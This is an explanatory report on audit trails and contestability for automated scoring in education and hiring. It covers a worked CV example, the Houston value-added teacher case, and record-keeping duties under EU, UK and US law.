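# Audit trails for automated decisions in education and hiring

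## What an audit trail is and why a challenged decision needs one

Schools, universities, exam boards and employers use software to score essays, flag exam candidates for suspected cheating, rank CVs and reject job applicants, sometimes before anyone has read the application. An audit trail is the set of records from which someone can later work out how such a decision was made, and it matters most when the person affected objects. These records cover the software's input, version and output, what a human then did with the output, and what the organisation told the person.

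An *automated evaluation* is a score, rank, classification or recommendation that software produces about a person and that feeds into a decision about them. The *vendor* makes or supplies the software, and the *deployer* is the school, university, exam board or employer that uses it. An *adverse outcome* is a decision that denies or reduces an opportunity, such as a rejection, a fail or a withdrawn offer. *Contestability* is the practical ability of the affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. A university that prints an appeals address on every letter does not provide this if candidates have no information on which to base an appeal.

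### From the submitted file to the letter

A hypothetical applicant with six years' experience uploads a two-column CV as a PDF for a job that requires five. PDFs often store the position of each piece of text on the page but not the reading order, so the software that extracts the text has to infer the order. Here it reads straight across both columns, puts the dates of a two-year course beside the applicant's main job, and counts two years' experience instead of six.

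The extracted text goes to the scoring tool, which returns 64 out of 100. The vendor updated the tool that week, and the older version would have returned 67 for the same text. The threshold is 65, which someone chose for an earlier vacancy with three times as many applicants and nobody has looked at since. The *first reviewer*, the person who sees the tool's output before the original decision, opens a list of names and scores with a red marker beside everyone under 65. She has 200 names to clear before lunch and confirms the rejections with one click. The applicant receives a letter saying that other candidates matched the role more closely.

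Something went wrong at every step, but the letter shows none of it. The applicant would have received the same wording if the extraction, version, threshold and human check had all been sound and he had simply been unqualified. An essay goes through similar steps, from scanned script to recognised text, mark, grade boundary, an examiner's brief check and results slip.

Notices can explain little even where the law prescribes what they must contain. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users reasons when they restrict content. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and removing a post is not the same as rejecting a candidate.

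### Two kinds of record and the link between them

The *decision record* is everything the deployer keeps about one decision on one person, from the input to the notice. For the applicant, it would include the PDF, the extracted text, the score, the reviewer's click and the letter. The *system record* covers the tool's versions, settings, thresholds, tests and approvals, and the dates on which they changed. The *audit trail* consists of the decision records and system records, linked and in time order, so that someone can reconstruct a past decision.

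A decision record containing a score of 64 is of limited use if nobody can establish which version of the system produced that score. If the record is linked to the version and settings used, an investigator can attempt a *replay*, which means running the recorded input through them again to see whether the output is the same.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail in much the same way and add that it should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes or deletions can be detected, though the design does not prevent them. They observe that after a harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads. They also want the trail to include approvals and waivers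 alongside the technical logs. This matters in the invented case, because the threshold of 65 was a human choice and no log of the tool's calculations would contain the reason for it.

The person affected by a decision needs to know which facts about them counted, whether those facts were right, and what they can do if not. An *appeal reviewer*, the person inside the organisation who reconsiders the decision after a challenge, needs the whole decision record, including what the first reviewer had on the screen. An outside inspector or a court needs to examine many decisions together, with some assurance that nobody altered the records beforehand. A single applicant cannot do the inspector's job. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a system in which people check only their own cases deals badly with departures from the rule that favour the person checking,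 and with discrimination, which appears only in a comparison across many people.

Giving everyone the full file does not solve this. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that too much information, or information in the wrong form, also makes decisions hard to understand. They say information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the particular people receiving it.

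### Explanation, justification and record

Deployers who want to be open about automated evaluations usually offer explanations. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) sets out Henin and Le Métayer's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation is descriptive and gives the person knowledge about the system itself, namely how it produced the output. A justification is normative and appeals to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm, by which one can judge the outcome good or bad.

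For the CV, the explanation might be that the applicant scored 64 against a threshold of 65, mainly because the tool counted two years of experience. The justification might be that the job requires five years because the postholder supervises trainees. The explanation is correct and the justification is reasonable, but the rejection is wrong because the applicant has six years of experience. Someone has to compare the PDF with the extracted text to find the error. A record makes this possible by preserving what happened, whether or not anyone has thought to ask about it.

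Explanations have a further weakness as evidence. Many tools are too complex to read directly, so a common method is to feed the model slightly altered versions of the input and fit a simpler formula to the outputs. As Tajouri and colleagues note, the result describes the simpler formula near that one case. It may be a good approximation, but it is a new calculation, often made after the decision, and cannot replace a record of the model version, input and output from the time.

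A justification can also hide the real reason for a decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company tells them it prefers local people to support the local economy, but the rule in fact serves to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Applicants cannot test this explanation. An inspector has a better chance if the system record contains the approval of the address rule, its date and the reason given at the time. Timing matters because, as Brandes observes, a reader cannot tell a reason written down later from a rationalisation, even if the reason is accurate. He draws on US administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted.

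Justification is still necessary. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. French university admissions support this argument. Since 2018 the national platform Parcoursup has matched school-leavers to courses, while each university applies its own criteria, some by hand and some with local algorithms. The ministry defends the system as lawful and technically sound. According to Tajouri and colleagues, rejected applicants mostly do not dispute that, but they believe that a good student deserves the course of their choice. They often receive a standard reply, partly because a single department can face 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period.

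Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer. They hold that a justification need not cite an external norm but must win the recipient's reasoned agreement. Their account may well be better for relations between a university and its applicants. The older one is easier to use for an audit trail, because a deployer can write down a norm in advance and an outsider can later compare the decision with it, whereas agreement depends on the recipient.

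### The Houston teachers

A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, centered on records that the teachers could not see. In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began to appraise teachers partly on student performance. This component made up half of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. To measure it, the district licensed a statistical model, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The fullest account of the case is the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

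A value-added model tries to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' progress on standardised tests. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. A further step divided that raw score by its standard error, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is:

Teacher Gain Index = raw EVAAS score ÷ standard error

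The index then placed the teacher in one of five bands. An index of 2 or more meant "well above" expected growth, one from −2 up to −1 meant "below", and anything under −2 meant "well below". A raw score of −3 with a standard error of 1.5 gives an index of exactly −2, which is "below". With a standard error of 1.4, the same raw score gives −2.14, which is "well below". The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, yet the two fell in different bands.

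In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It denied that anyone lost a job because of the score alone. From the district's files, the union's president identified twelve members whose contracts he concluded it had moved to end over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or took other posts before formal proceedings, and the district confirmed that four of them had received termination letters citing value-added scores.

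To check her score, a teacher had a general description of the method, a guide to reading her report, and a list of the students linked to her with the share of their teaching for which she was responsible. SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both teachers and the district. The district neither verified nor audited the scores, and it conceded that no teacher could recalculate her own. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores either.

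Finding an error would not have helped a teacher much. The district acknowledged that mistakes could occur, but told teachers it could not recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". Because each score depended on the others, a teacher needed the data behind all of them to verify her own. Similarly, a candidate's place in any ranking depends on who else is in it, so a decision record that holds only that candidate's data is not enough to reproduce it.

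The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take away property without due process of law, and a teacher under contract has a property interest in the job. Earlier rulings in the region required a school district to give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. The judge relied mainly on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and the urine samples no longer existed for a second test. The appeal court had overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director. The judge reasoned that Houston's teachers were in the same position. The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by making it disclose its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the proper remedy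 was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The judge defined accuracy narrowly. A score was accurate if the vendor's own formula, run on the right data by properly working software, produced it, which is nearly what a replay tests. The teachers lost their challenge to whether EVAAS measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools so long as they are rational. They also lost their claims of vagueness and unequal treatment. As part of the unequal treatment claim, they alleged that the district pressed supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the evidence did not settle the question. If the allegation was true, the classroom ratings were partly based on the scores they seemed to balance.

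On 4 May 2017, the court denied the district summary judgment on procedural due process, so that claim could go to trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported a settlement that October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher while that teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. It also agreed to set up a consultation panel on appraisal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The case produced no final judgment, and its reasoning protects people who already hold a secure public job, so a rejected applicant at a private firm cannot simply rely on it.

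### Where reviewability and the right to contest come from

The Houston judge saw a choice between exposing the vendor's secrets and abandoning the policy. Kroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, described a third option. Designers can build a system that lets an overseer verify that the organisation applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case, without publishing the rules in full. They call this property *procedural regularity*. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and with machine learning the code contains only the learning method, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. Designers therefore have to plan from the start for the system to produce the evidence an overseer needs. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation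 can still apply a bad rule consistently.

Cobbe and colleagues extend scrutiny from the software to the whole process around it. They call their approach *reviewability* and take it from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body generally ask whether it reached its decision properly, not whether the outcome was right. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask at each stage what records a later reviewer would need. The recruiter's forgotten threshold fits what they call *unwitting opacity*, which arises when the people responsible for a system conceal nothing but never think to record the organisational choices around it.

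Both of these frameworks concern what organisations should build and keep. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) focused on the people affected by automated decisions. Recent US proposals had concentrated on rules that apply before a system goes into use and on oversight of systems as a whole, and they argued for adding an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. As Brandes notes, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, but even a complete record creates neither a right to challenge the decision nor a procedure for doing so. Those have to come from the law, a contract or the deployer's own rules.

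## Finding out what the law requires in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A deployer in the European Union has two laws to read. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them. The AI Act of 2024 requires vendors and deployers to create and keep logs, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, which has included new rules on automated decisions since February 2026, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act.

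### Which tools the AI Act covers

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III. The education entry covers AI systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education someone should receive, or monitor for prohibited behaviour during tests. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Tools that score essays, flag exam candidates or rank CVs are therefore high-risk by default.

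The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers its output from its input. An online form that rejects applicants without a driving licence only applies a rule that a person wrote, so the Act does not cover it, though the GDPR still does.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The tool must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. As an example of the third, the Act's preamble describes software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has strayed from her usual grading pattern.

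The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking CVs by suitability very likely counts as profiling, so a vendor cannot claim the exemption by calling the ranking preparatory. Marking an essay is less clearly profiling, since the mark assesses a piece of work rather than the person. But if the mark counts towards a grade, the tool influences the outcome and so fails the exemption's main condition anyway.

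The software that misread the applicant's two-column CV in the earlier example is a harder case because turning a PDF into text looks like a narrow procedural task. If the deployer bought that software separately from the scoring tool, the Act's logging duty may not cover the step where the error occurred. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the tool and show the document to the authorities on request, and a deployer can also ask for a copy.

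Recruiters also paste CVs into general-purpose chatbots that were not sold for hiring. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the vendor's duties. The final text of the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term could take on all the vendor's duties without any right to the documents it needs to meet them.

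### When the duties start

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The wording of the articles on logging, oversight and log retention did not change. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the whole amended text, with additions in green and deletions in red.

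Article 111(2) gives a grace period to systems already on the market when the relevant rules begin to apply. According to recital 39, a system qualifies if the vendor placed the first unit of that type and model on the market before that date, and later units also qualify as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the grace period. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

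A private employer could therefore still be using a CV ranker in 2029 that is exempt from the Act's logging requirements, because the vendor first sold it in 2025 and has not significantly redesigned it. To check whether the exemption applies, the employer needs the date of first sale and a dated list of design changes. Both belong in the system record, so a deployer should ask for them when it signs the contract.

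### What the logs are for and who keeps them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, support the vendor's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. The article does not list helping an affected person contest a decision as a purpose of the logs. The text and its current start date are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

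The EU AI Act does not list what a hiring or education log must contain. Its only minimum list applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A vendor of CV software could meet Article 12 with a log of errors and restarts that would not help an applicant understand their score. Which fields to log is therefore a design decision that technical standards can inform.

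Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. Organisations must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the tool's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If a tool runs on the vendor's servers, a school may control no logs, and its ability to answer a challenge then depends on its contract.

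The vendor must also keep technical documentation, including a description of its changes to the tool, for ten years after the tool goes on the market, so this part of the system record lasts far longer than the logs. The documentation would show which version of the scoring tool was live when the applicant got 64, but no provision requires the employer to record why it set the threshold at 65.

### Telling people, overseeing the tool and explaining the decision

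Under Article 26(11), a deployer must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. These duties take effect in December 2027. Article 50 already applies to software that interacts directly with people, so an applicant who answers a chatbot's screening questions must be able to tell that it is a chatbot.

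Article 14 divides responsibility for human oversight between vendor and deployer. The vendor must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse the result. The deployer must assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do this. A recruiter who has to clear 200 names in a morning may have the authority to overrule a score, but not the time to do so or a view of the CV beside it. The Act does not require anyone to log what she did, although for biometric identification it requires a record of at least who checked the results.

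Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human was involved in the decision, which makes it wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

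It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. Recital 40 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it has nominally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk tools, and the rules that classify tools as high-risk are in a postponed section. An applicant could argue that Article 86 applies today, but a deployer could reasonably reply that no tool is high-risk yet. The cautious course for a deployer is to answer the applicant's request, since the GDPR may require much of the same information.

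### Who can demand the logs

From December 2027, Article 21 will require a vendor to give the competent authority access to logs the vendor controls when the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with authorities. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can obtain a vendor's documentation and its training and test data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to them, so a rejected applicant can prompt an inspection without having the right to see the logs.

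Article 77 gives equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights a separate way to obtain documents. Under the 2026 amendment, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Recital 36 clarifies that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask an organisation directly.

Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities order an organisation to hand over any information they need for their work, including personal data, and to give them access to its premises. They can therefore obtain any existing log about an applicant, but the GDPR does not require the vendor to create one.

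### What the GDPR already requires

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For exams and hiring, this is normally the deployer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contract and consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

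Article 15 lets people find out what personal data an organisation holds on them. The controller must answer within a month, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests, and must supply a copy of the data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, so this right depends on what counts as an automated decision.

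The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay loans. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

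The Court interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. On the facts put to the Court, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court was concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

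A rejected applicant may be in the same position between an employer and a testing company. The analogy is strongest where the testing company decides how to use candidates' data, as SCHUFA did. Many hiring vendors act on the employer's instructions, which makes the employer responsible for both the score and the rejection. Either way, having a person approve the result does not settle whether the decision was automated. If a firm's reviewers follow the tool in 198 of 200 cases, that is good evidence that they draw strongly on it, but the applicant can get that figure only from the firm's records.

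*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. An algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because none of these is concise and intelligible. The explanation must show the person which of their data the system used and how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

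For the applicant with the misread CV, such an explanation might read: "The system counted two years of relevant experience. With five years, your score would have been 79." He would spot the error at once. But the employer can honestly write the second sentence only after running the altered input through the system version and settings used to score him, which requires the same records as a replay.

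The Court also ruled on trade secrets, the obstacle in the Houston case. A controller that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person sees. The Court held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

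### Where the proposed GDPR changes stand

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both articles as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its version of Article 22 would turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would also let a controller treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer could defend automated rejections without showing that its staff could not have read the applications.

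The member states resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. In March the campaign group EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the governments' draft appeared to drop it. In June the Council's presidency listed the GDPR simplifications it still supported, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), and did not mention automated decisions.

The change to access requests has survived in a weaker form. Under current law, a person's motive for requesting their data does not matter. In 2023 the Court required a dentist to give a patient a first copy of his records free of charge, although he wanted them for a negligence claim. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse people who abuse the access right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That might include a job applicant gathering evidence for a discrimination claim. The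 governments' June draft, Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Turki, in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), reports a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend theirs.

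The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions. But members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

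### The United Kingdom

UK organisations can fall under the EU's AI Act if they sell tools in the EU or if someone uses the tools' output there. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The new rules cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling.

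Under the new UK Act, an employer no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a rejection, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In every case, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not work without a record of the decision, though the Act does not prescribe one. UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow them, because the EU Court decided both after Brexit.

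The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited vendors of recruitment tools, made almost 300 recommendations and published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender or ethnicity from a name. The ICO wants recruiters to assess the privacy risks before buying a tool, settle in the contract who is responsible for what, check for bias and tell candidates how the tool uses their data. The 2025 Act left the law behind this advice largely unchanged. The ICO's older guidance on automated decisions describes the former Article 22, so an employer should check that any page it relies on covers Articles 22A to 22D. In 2025 the ICO committed to rewriting that guidance and scrutinising recruitment more closely.

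For public exams in England, the regulator Ofqual adds a stricter rule. In its 2024 statement on artificial intelligence, it said that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work does not comply with its requirements, which call for human judgement in marking. It was more open to AI that checks the quality of human marking. An exam board has to be able to show that a human judged the script, so it needs a record of the human's mark as well as the software's. Ofqual's rules apply to exam boards for the qualifications it regulates, not to university degree exams or school mock exams.

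Exam candidates have narrower access rights in the UK than *Nowak* might suggest. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts candidates' written answers from the right of access, though not the examiner's comments, and lets the organisation delay a reply about marks until after results day. A candidate who wants a copy of the script may have to use the exam board's own procedure. The ICO can demand information and inspect an organisation's systems, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can require documents during a formal investigation.

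### Whether six months is long enough

A six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone brings a claim. Suppose a tool scores an application on 10 January and the employer rejects the candidate on 20 March. She requests her data on 1 May, and the employer uses its full extension and replies on 1 August. A log kept for exactly six months would have expired on 10 July. She may still have years to sue in France, which generally allows five years for employment discrimination claims. Germany normally gives a rejected applicant two months to raise a discrimination claim with the employer and three more to go to court. In Great Britain, the usual limit for bringing a discrimination claim against an employer to an employment tribunal has been three months, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends to six.

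The EU AI Act requires employers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A tool for selecting people serves decisions that they can challenge in court. On this reading, a French employer that deletes everything after six months has probably breached the Act. Other rules also give employers reason to keep records. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they complied, and EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count among those facts.

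This reply is persuasive for an employer that takes legal advice. It does little for a candidate whose employer set its software to delete logs at 180 days because that was the only number in the Act. She would have to prove that the period was too short without the log that might have shown why it mattered. Vendors' default settings will probably matter more than the word "appropriate". A deployer can avoid this problem by setting a period that covers the longest claim it could realistically face, subject to the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data longer than necessary.

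### Duties and dates

The AI Act dates below are for Annex III tools without a grace period.

| Duty | Who bears it | Content | Period | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (AI Act, Art. 12) | Vendor | Build the tool so that it records events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Lifetime of the tool | 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping logs (AI Act, Arts. 19 and 26) | Vendor and deployer, each for logs it controls | Automatically generated logs | Appropriate to the purpose, at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
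| Keeping technical documentation (AI Act, Art. 18) | Vendor | Design, testing and changes | Ten years after the tool goes on the market | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26) | Vendor designs for it; deployer assigns people | Competent people able to disregard or reverse the output | While the tool is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people (AI Act, Art. 26) | Deployer | That a high-risk tool makes or assists decisions about them | Workers: before use; others: no time stated | 2 December 2027 |
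| Explanation (AI Act, Art. 86) | Deployer | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | 2 August 2026 on paper; arguably 2 December 2027 |
| Access for authorities (AI Act, Art. 21) | Vendor; deployers must cooperate | Logs under its control | On reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
| Access to data and logic (GDPR, Art. 15) | Controller, usually the deployer | Copy of the data; for automated decisions, how the system used them | One month, extendable by two | Since 25 May 2018 |
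| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Art. 22) | Controller, which can include the firm that produces the score | A permitted ground, plus human intervention and a way to contest | Every such decision | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Safeguards for automated decisions (UK GDPR, Arts. 22A–22D) | Controller | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Every significant decision without meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |
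| Human judgement in marking (Ofqual) | Exam boards regulated in England | AI may not be the sole marker | Every regulated assessment | Already applies |

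## Finding out what the law requires in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR or the AI Act. A deployer has to work out its duties from federal rules on hiring records and student files, which predate CV-ranking software by decades, and from newer state laws. Of the state laws, Colorado's matters most here because it covers both hiring and education and lets a rejected person ask for a human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has put its enforcement on hold.

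### Federal hiring records

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin by employers with at least 15 employees. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it against private employers. The EEOC's record-keeping rule, section 1602.14 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (29 CFR 1602.14), requires private employers to keep any hiring record they have made or kept, including application forms, for one year from the date of the record or of the decision, whichever is later. State and local governments, school districts and universities must keep theirs for two years.

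The candidate in the European example was scored on 10 January and rejected on 20 March. A private American employer would have to keep her records until 20 March the following year. She would have 180 days to file a discrimination charge, or 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a similar law, so her deadline would be 14 January at the latest, about two months before the employer could discard her records. Once she files, the employer must keep everything relevant until the case ends, including the other candidates' application forms and test papers. These are essential when candidates are ranked, because her place depended on theirs.

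The rule requires an employer to keep records but not to create them. If a tool displays a score and never stores it, the employer can argue that it had nothing to keep. The rule does not mention software versions or thresholds, and it gives the applicant no right to see her file. She will usually have to file a charge or a lawsuit to see it.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, apply to any procedure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including a CV ranker. Employers should keep records showing how their procedures affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group, and larger employers should check each job for adverse impact at least once a year. Agencies generally measure adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates. If a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer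 needs evidence that it is valid, meaning that it measures or predicts something the job requires, and a vendor's reputation or promotional literature does not count as evidence.

Under the Guidelines, an employer that documents the validity of a procedure with a cut-off score should also describe how it determined that score. The EU AI Act has no such provision. For the invented applicant who scored 64 against a threshold of 65, the description would explain why the threshold was 65. The provision applies only to employers that have to show validity, and the Guidelines are not binding in the way a statute is.

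The Guidelines also rest on a legal theory that the federal government now disfavours. Under *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue because Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, but an employer should check the Guidelines' current status before designing its records to meet them.

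### Student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive money from US Department of Education programmes. That includes nearly all public schools and most universities, but few private schools. The rights it grants belong to the parents until the student turns 18 or enters higher education.

Under FERPA, an institution must let the student or parent inspect education records within 45 days of a request, and must respond to reasonable requests to explain them. Education records are those that directly relate to a student and that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. A stored essay score or cheating flag is therefore an education record even if it sits on a vendor's server. FERPA does not require schools to keep these records, but a school may not destroy one while a request to see it is outstanding.

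A student who finds information that is inaccurate or misleading can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, who may be a school official. The student can present evidence and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The school must give a written decision based on the evidence presented and explain its reasons. A student who loses can add a statement, which the school must keep with the disputed record and disclose whenever it discloses that record.

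FERPA lets a student contest whether a school recorded a grade accurately, but not whether the teacher should have given a higher one. The law's sponsors explained this in 1974, and a federal appeals court took the same view in *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990). If essay software calculated 81 and the school recorded 18, the student can have the record amended, but FERPA offers no remedy if the software itself gave a good essay 18. If handwriting recognition software misread the essay, the student could argue that the recognised text is an inaccurate record of what she wrote, but FERPA would not oblige the school to mark the corrected text again.

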